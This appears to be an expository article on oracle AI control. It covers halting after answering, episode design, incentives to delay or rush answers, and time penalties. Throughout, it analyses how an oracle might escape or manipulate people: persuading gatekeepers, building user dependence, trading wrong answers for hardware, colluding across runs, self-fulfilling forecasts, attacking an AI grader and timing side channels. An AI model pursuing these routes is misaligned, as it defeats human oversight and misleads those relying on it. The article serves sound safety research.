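# Question-answering AI systems that shut down once they answer, and their incentives over when to answer

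## What it means to halt a question-answering system when it answers

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle at length and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

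A *terminate-on-output design* automatically halts an oracle as soon as it commits to an answer, so it has no time afterwards to watch what people do with the answer or to plan its next one. Such designs are meant to prevent a machine from building up power or influence over a long series of answers. Halting removes much of that danger under certain conditions, but the system still decides when to answer.

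### One question and its score

Take an engineer who asks an oracle whether a certain bridge design will carry a 40-tonne lorry. The answer is yes or no. Before it has done any work the system can only guess, and it has an even chance of guessing right. Suppose that each hour of computing halves the chance of error. The chance of a correct answer after t hours is then

a(t) = 1 − 0.5 × 2^(−t)

which gives 0.75 after one hour, 0.875 after two and about 0.94 after three, and which never quite reaches 1.

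Some time later the engineers load a test span and compare the result with the answer. The *score* is the number that rates the answer, here 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The designers build or train the system to maximize its average score. Because the score is either 1 or 0, the expected score is a(t).

An *episode* is one run of the system, from when it receives a question to the end of the period whose rewards its designers built it to maximise. The bridge oracle's episode covers one question and one score. If the designers had built it to maximise its total score over a year of questions, the whole year would be a single episode, however many answers it gave. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat single-question episodes as crucial for one of their designs, an oracle that can only pick from a list of permitted answers. They argue that if its reward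 covers answers beyond the next one, it might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but together let it escape.

A design gives an *incentive* for something if that thing would raise the expected score, whether or not a given system acts on it. For example, if the bridge oracle has one hour, a machine twice as fast does two hours' work in that time and raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.875. The design therefore gives an incentive for faster hardware, even if nobody programmed in an interest in hardware. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that the goal and the environment together produce such secondary objectives. Under their formal test, there is an incentive on a variable if also controlling it would raise the best expected score the system can reach.

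A system can benefit from a faster machine without having any way to get one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable when its decision can influence its score through that variable. In a diagram where arrows stand for causes, this requires a path from the decision to the variable and on to the score. The paper's example is a program that recommends posts and is scored on clicks: the posts shift a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. The bridge oracle has no such path through hardware when it answers a single question, because the computing is over by the time anyone reads the answer, but it would have one if it were given a second question.

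### Why designers want a halt

An oracle that keeps running can use its answers to get things, such as more computing power. In an informal argument summarised on LessWrong, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons that forming correct beliefs is a goal like any other and that more computing power helps achieve it, so an oracle might work out that it would answer better if all the matter outside its box were turned into computing hardware.

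The system can't do this physically, but it could persuade its readers to do it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's companion paper to the 2012 article, puts social engineering, the manipulation of people through conversation, at the top of its list of an oracle's dangerous tools. Its evidence is a game in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to gain $10 if they refused to let him out. He persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five informal trials with $10 at stake are weak evidence, but they suggest that text alone can persuade someone who has agreed in advance not to be persuaded. The companion paper also describes a slower route, in which an oracle becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

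An oracle that gives up reward on one answer to earn more on later ones needs enough later questions to recover the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bridge oracle answers a series of questions, with an hour for each, and maximises its total reward. Honest answers earn 0.75 each. A wrong first answer about the bridge would earn nothing, but it would persuade the engineers to double the oracle's hardware, which would raise the reward for each later answer to 0.875. This manipulative policy breaks even after six more questions. Over eight questions in total, it earns 6.125, while the honest policy earns 6. If the oracle answers only one question, the manipulative policy earns nothing.

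In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proves a result of this form for influence over a person. In his model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the oracle's advice. In each round the oracle either gives its most helpful answer or "cultivates", which means sending a slightly less useful message that builds dependence and raises ε by η(1 − ε). The oracle's reward is the user's approval, and a user who already relies on it approves more readily. Cultivating therefore lowers approval by c in the current round and raises it by α per unit of added reliance in every later round, with each round's gain worth γ times the previous round's.

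Oberman sets c = 0.1, η = 0.01, α = 1 and γ = 0.95. For a user who starts with no reliance, one cultivating message in the first round gives up 0.1 and brings in 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), with one term for each remaining round. That gain is about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, less than the 0.1 given up, and about 0.102 in a session of 16. So the optimal oracle cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones. If the oracle halts at its first answer, the session lasts one round and the sum is zero.

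Shortening the session removes a reason for the system to build influence but, as Oberman points out, does not limit how much influence it has. A user who trusts the oracle from the outset will follow its only answer, and a bridge built on bad advice remains after the reset. Nor does the reset restore skills that people have lost by relying on advice. Oberman's model also assumes that the reset returns the user's reliance to a fixed starting level, whereas switching off a machine leaves the user's habits in place. This difference affects the system's incentive only if its objective extends beyond its answer, since otherwise the user's later reliance adds nothing to its score.

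### The reset, and the oracle that values its successors

One way to cut the series short is to reset the oracle after each answer, a precaution the companion paper adopts from the 2012 article. The next question then goes to a system in its original starting state, with no memory of the last one. A terminate-on-output design automates the first half of this reset by stopping the system as soon as it commits to an answer.

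*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says that resetting the oracle prevents "certain types of long term plans" and ranks the reset as more useful than limiting what the oracle can read. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which restates the 2012 list of precautions, says the reset is meant to stop the oracle from engaging in long-term social engineering through its answers. The oracle cannot continue such an effort from one conversation to the next because the reset erases its memory of earlier ones.

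The reset fails if the oracle values later copies of itself. Armstrong classes the reset as capability control, which restricts what an oracle can do or know but doesn't change its goal. If that goal counts the scores of every copy that will ever run, the calculation for eight questions is the same as before. The first copy gives up 0.75 and its seven successors gain 0.125 each, for a total of 6.125, compared with 6 otherwise. No copy needs to remember the plan, because the engineers keep the faster machine.

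A halt therefore has to be paired with a goal that does not extend beyond the episode, which is the condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke impose. The companion paper mentions a related but softer tool, a high discount rate on future utility, which makes distant gains hardly count. Writing down such a goal is easier than ensuring that a system has it. The same paper acknowledges that when a system learns its goal from feedback, its designers cannot be sure what goal it has learned.

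One commenter on the forum post *Oracle paper* thinks that even a selfish oracle could be a problem. Some answers might raise the odds of release for all future oracles, for example because one freed oracle would take power and free the rest. Each oracle would then be better off if an earlier one had given such an answer. The commenter adds that the link need not be causal, apparently meaning that an oracle could treat its own choice as evidence of what similar systems had already chosen. This reasoning is demanding, since the system has to model its predecessors, assume they reason as it does, and expect them to try to free it. But if a system did reason this way, halting it after it answered would not stop it from giving such an answer.

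### The decision the halt leaves open

Halting a system when it answers controls what happens afterward, but something in the system still determines when it stops computing and commits to an answer. Because that timing affects the score, the system can have incentives over when to answer. If more computing makes a correct answer more likely, the system can gain by delaying. If something limits the length of the run, it can gain by extending the run, for instance by interfering with the clock. If the score depends on what people do with the answer, it can gain by answering at a time when they will read the answer and act on it. If answers stop counting after a deadline, it can gain by rushing. Designers have proposed remedies for some of these incentives, including timed answers and the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when no person sees what it wrote.

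All four are facts about designs. Only observation can show whether a particular system delays or rushes its answer. An incentive of this kind concerns what optimal policies would gain from controlling a variable, while intention, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes it, concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Real systems are seldom optimal, and a slow one may be slow for reasons unrelated to its score.

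*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) has useful terms for the gap. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner engages in the behaviour. An incentive to delay is present in the bridge oracle as soon as the designers let it choose when to answer, because a(t) keeps rising. If the oracle still answers within the minute, its training might not have revealed the incentive, or it might be too weak a learner to have found it.

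Krueger and colleagues also showed how easily learners can start to act on a hidden incentive. In one test a learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the right prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Although the measure of performance stayed the same, this could produce high rates of failure, with learners accepting a loss now for easier predictions later. Moving the learners between environments, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the easier predictions, fixed the problem in this test but did not work well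 in a larger simulation of content recommendation.

The environments were deliberately simple, so that a learner would find the trick if anything in its training encouraged it, and the rates are little evidence about large systems. But the mechanism also applies to oracles that halt. Even if each run ends when the oracle answers, a developer who keeps the versions that did best over many linked runs is selecting for performance over a longer period than one episode, which can bring back the incentives that halting was meant to remove.

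## The order of answering, halting, reading and scoring

A run of a terminate-on-output design contains four events: the system commits to an answer, which it can then no longer change; it halts; someone reads the answer; and the score becomes final. The design fixes only that the system halts right after committing. Its designers still have to decide when people read the answer and when the score becomes final, and the system's incentives towards its readers depend on both choices.

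Under the causal test of Everitt and colleagues, a system can have an incentive to influence an event only if a chain of causes leads from that event to the score. The order matters because nothing that happens after the score is final can be part of that chain.

The system must commit to an answer before anyone can read or score it. Halting, reading and scoring can then happen in any of six orders. The table assumes a system that maximises its score. The "scorer" is the person or program that produces that score.

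| Order after the answer | What the score can depend on | What the system has reason to influence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| score, halt, read | the scorer | the scorer | a program compares the answer with a key |
| score, read, halt | the scorer | the scorer | the same check, with the machine left on |
| halt, score, read | the scorer and events before scoring | the scorer, and any event it can affect without a reader | a forecast in a sealed envelope |
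| halt, read, score | the scorer, the readers and what they do | the readers, through the answer alone | a forecast that people act on |
| read, halt, score | the same, plus what the system does while people read | the readers, through the answer and further messages | a chat assistant whose users rate it after it closes |
| read, score, halt | the same | the same | a chat assistant whose users rate it as they talk |

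In three of these orders, someone reads the answer while the machine is still running, which a terminate-on-output design is meant to prevent. In the other three, the answer is scored before the halt, after the halt but before anyone reads it, or after people have read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that an oracle with no score at all would be safe but useless. In their example, the operators switch the oracle off before anyone sees the answer, and nothing else distinguishes a good answer from a bad one, so it has no reason to manipulate its readers or to help them. They propose instead a counterfactual oracle, which an automatic process scores only in rare random events called erasures.

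### When the episode outlasts the machine

The halt need not be the end of the episode. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, an oracle picks the company whose stock will do best over the next week. People read the answer and act on it, and at the end of the week they compare the pick with the rest of the list. With |L| companies on the list and the pick finishing in place r, the reward is

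R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

so the top stock earns 1 and the bottom one 0. Switching the machine off on Monday changes nothing in this formula. The reward still depends on a week of trading by people who have read the answer.

Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle and required every entry to state how long the episode lasts. The oracle has to get its reward by the end of the episode, so if the true outcome comes later, someone has to estimate it. In one of the post's examples, the oracle names a research team to fund, the funders also pick a team at random, and the oracle gets its reward if its team has done better after a year. The episode therefore includes a year of human reactions. The funders could instead end the episode the same afternoon and reward the oracle according to an expert's guess about the two teams. The year's events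 would no longer affect the score, but the oracle would then gain by matching the expert's guess, even where that guess was wrong.

If a run's score isn't final when the run ends, it can also depend on the next run. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, and that a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward and terminate the first oracle before starting the second, and no problem arises. If they can only check the two halves together, the first oracle's reward depends on what the second one writes, and the two could collude on a message that is dangerous as a whole. To prevent this, the designers have to make the first oracle's score final before the second run begins, not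 just halt that oracle on time.

### Reward before the halt, and aims about the world

Whether halting removes an incentive depends on what the system values. Suppose a bridge oracle computes for three hours, answers "yes" with a 0.9375 chance of being right, and halts. The engineers rely on the answer 60% of the time if the oracle gives it alone, and 90% of the time if it adds a slanted paragraph.

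If the oracle maximises the reward it receives before halting, and a program checks its answer against a key in that time, both versions are worth 0.9375, because what the engineers do afterwards doesn't affect the reward. If the oracle instead values a state of the world in which the engineers rely on a correct answer, the bare version is worth 0.9375 × 0.6, or about 0.56, and the slanted version 0.9375 × 0.9, or about 0.84. The oracle halts at the same moment under either aim. Halting prevents it from acting later, but its aim has already influenced how it words the answer.

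The oracle that maximises reward before the halt gets the same reward whatever happens afterwards. It is indifferent between the two versions, so it might attach the slanted paragraph by accident, and its reward doesn't fall if its answer leads to a disaster the next day.

Even a modest-sounding aim about the world can cause trouble. Armstrong's forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* looks for ways to penalise an AI for changing the world. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Seeing the word makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Because the oracle was built to leave the world as it would otherwise have been, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself. Halting once it had answered would stop the oracle from doing this after the sneeze, but if it could foresee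 the sneeze, it would have a reason to arrange the destruction before answering. Another commenter replies that nobody could foresee this, because as far as the oracle can tell, one sneeze doesn't change the chance of a hurricane. That seems right about sneezes, but it doesn't cover effects that an oracle could predict, such as those of an answer that settles a theorem on which a new energy technology depends.

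"Reward received before the halt" is hard to apply to a trained system, because a program usually grades an answer after the run that produced it has ended, and then adjusts the model's parameters. Once training is over, there may be no reward at all. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls the system's utility "a kind of fiction" in that situation, but argues that the system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. If so, the order of events matters more in training than in use. If developers trained the bridge oracle on engineers' ratings and then deployed it with a halt and no ratings, it would go on writing the kind of answer that engineers rated highly.

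Even the right order in training doesn't guarantee that an oracle learns the right aim. If every training question has an answer key and the score is final before anyone reads the answer, an oracle that values only the result of the check could earn exactly the same scores as one that values being right about the world, so training would not favor either. Their answers might differ only when someone asks for a forecast.

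### Three cases

In the simplest case, a program checks the answer against a key before the machine halts. Suppose the engineers have already put a load on a test span and locked the result in a file. The program compares the oracle's "yes" with the file, the score becomes final, and then the machine stops. Everitt and colleagues include ordinary supervised learning in this category, because the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers, and also theorem proving, where a program can check a proposed proof. An oracle that maximises this score gains nothing from its readers, though one that values being used still does.

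The oracle could still attack the scorer, though. The risk is small when a program compares a one-word answer with another word, but greater when an AI model grades a long text. One entry in the contest proposed asking an oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model measuring how closely its text resembled the real ones. The entrant pointed out that if this model were insecure, the oracle might write text that attacked it. Halting the oracle wouldn't help, since the attack is complete once the text reaches the grader.

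A forecast scored a month later is a harder case, because the score depends on what happens after the oracle halts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the question is whether the council will close the bridge within a month. If the council reads "no", it carries on as before and closes the bridge with probability 0.05, so "no" has an expected score of 0.95. If it reads "yes", it becomes alarmed and closes the bridge with probability 0.99, so "yes" has an expected score of 0.99. The oracle therefore does better by answering "yes", although the bridge would very probably have stayed open if it had answered "no". The oracle will have been off for a month when the score arrives, but this doesn't change either expected score.

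Everitt and colleagues give a financial example in which a trusted system predicts that a stock will be worth nothing in a week, the prediction helps to bankrupt the company, and the system earns full reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that the danger grows with the oracle's freedom to choose its phrasing. It also points out that when people ask about future risks, they want a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling forecast. An oracle scored on whether its forecast comes true would score badly for such a warning, because preventing the harm makes the forecast false.

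Reading the answer before scoring it does no harm if the answer can't affect what it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow a weaker condition, "top answer preserving", which holds when the same answer would earn the highest expected reward whether the oracle stays silent or people hear what it says. A forecast naming a stock that was going to lead the market anyway may meet this condition even if it pushes the stock's price up further. The council's bridge fails it, because publication changes the best answer from "no" to "yes".

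The engineers could avoid the problem by sealing the forecast until the month is over and scoring it before they open it, but then they couldn't read the forecast until the month it covers had passed.

If the score is the reader's rating, scoring cannot come before reading, because the reader must read the answer to rate it. Halting limits the oracle to one message, but that message still scores higher if it pleases the reader, whether or not it is true.

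### Burning the machine before reading the answer

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed reading the answer only after the whole period that the system's utility function covers. The other commenters call him Paul, and he is apparently the researcher Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong thanks in the post. The operators put the AI in a well-insulated box and give it a utility function and one storage register for its answer. After thirty minutes they shred everything in the box except the register. After an hour they take the register out and read it.

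During that hour the AI is penalized for affecting the world outside. A random event determines whether the AI's actions take effect, and the penalty is the difference between the worlds the AI expects in the two cases. The penalty covers only that hour, and the register stays shut until the hour is over, so the AI isn't penalized for any effect the answer has on its readers.

Yudkowsky asks whether this amounts to giving the AI a utility function that ignores everything beyond the next hour, limiting its answer to a set number of bits, and blowing up the rest of the computer. If so, he says, the penalty adds nothing to safety. The commenter replies that the penalty is a formal way of saying "stay in the box" during that hour. An AI with an hour to secure a reward signal might break out and kill everyone to get it, and the penalty discourages this.

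His own reservation is that the AI could choose its answer maliciously, and he is very sceptical that anyone can prevent this. In an earlier comment, he says that getting the AI to limit the impact of its answer is not a realistic goal. Another participant objects that a system which cares only about correct answers within the hour has no reason to be malicious, and that a malicious system would not be the one described.

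Both can be right, because they have different aims. The one-hour limit applies to the penalty, but it applies to the AI's goal only if the designers also write it into the utility function. In the commenter's own example, the goal is to get people to press a reward button. If a press counts at any time, people can press the button after reading the answer, so the AI has a reason to write something that makes them press it. Burning the box then confines the AI's influence to what fits in the register, which is useful but a weaker guarantee than removing that reason. An AI with such a goal might also send out helpers that wait for the hour to pass. The commenter thinks this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box during the hour, which would trigger the penalty.

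He also doubts that anyone could define the hour's effects, the inside of the box or the random event precisely enough for an AI to use them. The procedure also reduces accuracy somewhat. The bridge oracle would be right with probability 0.65 after thirty minutes of computing, compared with 0.75 after the full hour. The procedure suits only questions that a scorer can settle before the hour ends. A proof qualifies if a program can check it in time, but a forecast for next month qualifies only if the designers accept an estimate in place of the outcome.

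### What sets off the halt, and what has to stop

All of this assumes that the designers have said exactly what counts as an output. In the burning proposal, the output is whatever the register holds when the operators shred the rest, and the clock triggers the halt. A design that halts when the system answers needs a definition that covers every way the run can affect someone outside. If engineers can watch the oracle's working notes, they are reading it before it halts. A web search or a request to another program also reaches the outside world. Designers can block these channels, or count the first use of any of them as the answer and halt there. If they do neither, the design falls under the table's orders in which the machine is still running.

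The timing of the answer is also a channel for information. Yudkowsky lists the timing of the display and radiation from the circuits among the things an AI could still exploit if its designers treated them as equivalent to doing nothing. Suppose the bridge oracle can answer in any of sixty minutes and the engineers can see which one it chose. A yes-or-no answer then has 120 distinguishable forms, which carry almost 7 bits instead of 1. If the designers trusted only messages of up to 5 bits, this would exceed their limit even though the answer is still one word. The engineers can close this channel by reading the register at a set time.

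The design also needs a rule for silence, because if a blank doesn't count as an output, an oracle that says nothing never triggers the halt. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank among the permitted answers when they define a top answer preserving question. In the theorem example from the forum discussion, the oracle reasons that refusing to answer might reveal even more than "yes", because it would show how much the answer mattered.

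Partial output raises a similar difficulty because language models produce text piece by piece. If the first piece triggers the halt, the engineers get only a fragment. If the halt waits for an end marker and the text appears on a screen as the model writes it, people may read most of the answer while the system is still running, and the system can delay the marker indefinitely. The simplest fix is to store the text out of sight, freeze it when the model produces the end marker, stop the machine, and only then release the text. The commitment then has a definite time, when the store stops accepting changes.

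The designers also have to list the processes that stop. Halting the main program achieves little if copies or helper programs keep running elsewhere, so the list has to include everything the run has started. If scoring comes after the halt, the scorer has to stay off the list and run where the oracle can't alter it. The answer may also be a program. Armstrong's post on reduced impact begins with a "master" AI whose single action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI, which then acts in the world. The disciple would keep running even if the master halted as soon as it finished writing.

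## Why a system scored only on accuracy gains by delaying its answer

Once the designers have settled what counts as an answer, the bridge oracle must choose, at every point in its run, whether to give its current best answer and halt or keep computing. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, and a system's *stopping rule* is the rule it uses to decide when to answer. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, and nothing else can end the run, the bridge oracle can always raise its expected score by answering a little later.

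### Free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by observing first. His forerunners included Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, in a neglected 1931 article (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

Suppose the bridge oracle has computed for an hour and gives "yes" a probability of 0.75. In another hour it can run a check. With probability 5/6 the check supports "yes", and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.875. With probability 1/6 it goes against "yes", the probability of "yes" falls to 0.125, and the oracle switches to "no". Either way, its answer is then right with probability 0.875. If the oracle ran the check but answered "yes" regardless, it would be right with probability 5/6 × 0.875 + 1/6 × 0.125 = 0.75, the same as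 if it had answered at once, so the whole gain comes from the cases in which it changes its answer.

Good's proof generalises this. An agent who answers now has to pick one answer x to cover every result e that the observation might have had. An agent who waits can pick a different answer for each result:

max over x of Σ P(e) S(x, e) ≤ Σ P(e) [max over x of S(x, e)]

Here P(e) is the probability of result e, and S(x, e) is the expected score of answer x once the agent knows e. The two sides are equal when the same answer is best whatever the result. For example, a weak check that could move the oracle's probability of "yes" from 0.75 only to 0.7 or 0.8 would not change its answer from "yes" or its expected score from 0.75.

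The proof assumes that the observation is free, that the agent updates its beliefs by the standard rule (the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence), and that it then picks the answer with the highest expected score. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that the agent is unsure about. The proof also assumes that observing doesn't change the facts in question. If the engineers start revising the design whenever the bridge oracle takes more than a day, for example, an extra day of computing can make its answer worse, because it has been analysing a design that has since changed. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted claim clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes.

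Good's theorem applies less directly to computing than to observing. The ideal agent in his proof already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so computing would teach it nothing. To cover a machine that needs hours to compute an answer, one has to treat the result of a computation like the result of an experiment, unknown beforehand and with a probability for each possible outcome. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) builds its theory of when to stop thinking on this idea. If computations are treated this way, the inequality holds for them too, provided the machine's expectations about its own computations are right on average. A real system can fail that condition, for instance if computing for longer leads it to abandon correct answers.

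### No best hour to answer

Every hour of computing makes the bridge oracle more likely to be right, though by less and less. The third hour adds 0.0625 to the probability, and the tenth still adds about 0.0005. Answering an hour later is always better, so there is no best time to answer. An oracle that decides each hour by comparing "answer now" with "answer in an hour" will always wait. It never answers and so scores 0, which is less than it would have expected from guessing at the start.

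The philosopher John Pollock posed this problem in a 1983 puzzle. He asked when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle.

Another version has the same odds as the bridge oracle. In Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003), a person in hell may ask the devil for a way out only once. The devil tosses one coin if the person asks on the first day, two on the second, and so on, and the person goes free if any coin lands heads. The chance of escape is 1/2 on the first day, 3/4 on the second and 7/8 on the third. In the discussion at Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), a commenter sets out the argument for waiting one more day, sees that it implies never taking the offer, and says that it must be wrong although he can't find the mistake.

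*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) finds a mistake in a close relative of these puzzles. Its protagonist can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, and each evening God offers him the same deal again. He accepts every time and never leaves Hell. He mistakenly judges each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. The bridge oracle above makes the same error. Waiting an hour is better than answering now only if the oracle eventually answers. If it can foresee that it will always wait, it should answer now and get 0.75 instead of nothing.

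Avoiding that error still doesn't produce a best time, because a plan to answer at hour 20 is worse than a plan to answer at hour 21, and the same is true of every later hour. Arntzenius and his co-authors argue that when every option has a better one above it, there is no single answer to what one should do. If the payoff has an upper limit, though, they offer the vague guideline of picking a large number. This is decent advice for the bridge oracle, because a plan to answer after 20 hours leaves about a one in two million chance of error.

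The oracle then has to stick to the plan. When hour 20 arrives, waiting one more hour looks better again, and an oracle that can revise its plan has the same reason to do so as before. For such cases, Arntzenius and colleagues recommend the ability to bind oneself, meaning to make a plan that one's later self can't change. They say that an agent without this ability may end in disaster without being irrational at any step. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence of the decision rule has surprising consequences in other debates and that philosophers should reject it.

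Designers of an oracle don't have to settle that dispute, because they can limit the run themselves instead of relying on the oracle to pick a large number and stick to it. Even without a limit, an actual computer would probably stop. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the oracle's accuracy rounds to exactly 1 after 53 hours, and a program that compares rounded figures would then calculate no further gain from waiting. The practical problem is therefore less an oracle that never answers than one that answers two days late for a gain too small for anyone to notice.

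### Waiting for the outcome

The bridge oracle delays to compute. An oracle that forecasts events can also gain by waiting for the outcome. Suppose people ask it who will win an election in 30 days, and it can read the news while it runs. After an hour, it has learned all it can from the polls and is 80% confident in one candidate. If it answers after the votes are counted, it will be right. An accuracy score therefore gives it 0.8 for a forecast and 1 for reporting the result, although only the forecast is useful.

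Good's theorem covers this case without raising the problem of logical knowledge, since the count is an ordinary observation. The two reasons for waiting call for different remedies, though. If the designers cut off the news feed when the run begins, the oracle can't learn the result however long it waits, but it can still gain by computing. Faster hardware shortens the time needed for computing but doesn't bring the election forward. Designers can also refuse any answer that arrives after the polls open, which stops the oracle from reporting the known result but still lets it wait for the last opinion poll.

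Organisers of forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to put probabilities on future events, have had to deal with the same temptation to delay. In the tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011, the organisers calculated a forecaster's error for each day a question was open, then averaged the daily errors. Each forecast counted until the forecaster changed it, so someone who became certain only on the last day got credit for that certainty on just one day.

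Whether a forecaster gains by waiting depends largely on how the organisers score days without a forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and each day's error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. One forecaster gives the eventual outcome 80% on the first day and never changes it, for an average error of 0.04. Another makes no forecast until the last day, then gives that outcome 100%. If the organisers average only over the days on which a person had a forecast, the second forecaster wins with an error of 0. If they treat each blank day as a forecast of 50%, the second forecaster's average error is about 0.25. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a method similar to the second rule. It averages points over a question's life and gives none for the time before a person's first forecast.

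An oracle that halts when it answers can't update its forecast, but designers can still score it this way by letting its only answer stand for the rest of the period. Suppose they give the bridge oracle a 24-hour window and count each blank hour as a guess, worth 0.5. If it answers after t hours, its average score is

0.5 × t/24 + a(t) × (1 − t/24)

which is highest at about 3.9 hours, when the oracle is right with probability 0.967. The election oracle gains even less from delay. It averages close to 0.8 by answering early and close to 0.5 by waiting for the count. In effect the averaging charges for time, and designers can also do that directly.

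### A price on time

If the bridge oracle scores 1 or 0 as before but loses c points for each hour it uses, its expected score for answering after t hours is a(t) − ct.

| Hours | Chance of being right | Expected score at 0.01 an hour | Expected score at 0.05 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.788 |
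| 4 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.934 | 0.734 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.932 | 0.692 |

At the lower penalty of 0.01 per hour, the oracle should stop after the fifth hour, because the sixth adds less than 0.008 to the chance of being right. At the higher penalty of 0.05 per hour, it should stop after the third, because the fourth adds about 0.03. In general, it should stop when the next hour's gain is smaller than the hourly penalty.

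To find the exact moment, set the rate at which accuracy rises equal to the price:

0.5 × ln 2 × 2^(−t) = c

t = log₂(ln 2 / 2c)

At c = 0.01, the oracle answers after about 5.1 hours with 98.6% accuracy, and at c = 0.05, after about 2.8 hours with 92.8% accuracy. Each halving of the hourly penalty c delays the answer by exactly one more hour. If c is above about 0.35, the oracle's best choice is to guess immediately. As c approaches zero, the stopping time grows without limit, which brings back the earlier problem of indefinite delay.

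Hay and his co-authors trace this way of thinking to 1968, when James Matheson noted that decision theory could settle how much to compute, and Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it from the late 1980s. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. A system stops when no computation has positive value. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) presents the same trade-off as three curves, showing the quality of the decision, the cost of computing, and the difference between them. The table shows this in numbers.

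Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal system will stop if there is any positive penalty for each computation. The expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. For the bridge oracle, perfect information would raise the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so with a penalty of 0.01 an hour it should expect to compute for no more than 50 hours. The true figure is about five hours, so the bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the accuracy curve.

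The bound applies to the average number of simulations, and a single run can last much longer. In one example, a system chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, and it simulates the uncertain option to find out which. A success and a failure cancel out and return the system to its initial estimate, so no fixed number of simulations guarantees that it will have finished, although the chance of a very long run shrinks exponentially with its length. In other settings, there is a provable limit on every run. If the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative has a known value, the optimal system never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the penalty for each simulation. With a penalty of 0.01, the limit is 22.

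The simple rule about the next hour can also go wrong. Hay and colleagues call a system that looks only one computation ahead "myopic". They show that it never computes when the optimal system would stop, but that it often stops too early, because changing one's mind can take more than one computation. Suppose a proof takes 40 hours and doesn't improve the oracle's accuracy until it is complete, when accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 1. With a penalty of 0.01 an hour, the oracle would lose 0.4 for the time and gain 0.5 in accuracy, so it should do the proof. But the first hour by itself gains nothing, so a myopic oracle guesses immediately. In the bridge example, the myopic rule is right because the gains shrink steadily.

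A time penalty prevents endless delay, but designers have to set its rate, and no single rate suits every question. At 0.05 points an hour, the 40-hour proof is not worth doing, and even an ideal oracle would guess. At 0.01 points an hour, the election oracle would lose 7.2 points by waiting 30 days for the count and gain 0.2, so it answers at once. On election night, with the result 12 hours away, it would lose 0.12 points by waiting and still gain 0.2, so it waits. Some developers penalise language models for long working during training, which is one form of time penalty. If a penalty depends on a clock, the oracle scores higher when the clock runs slow.

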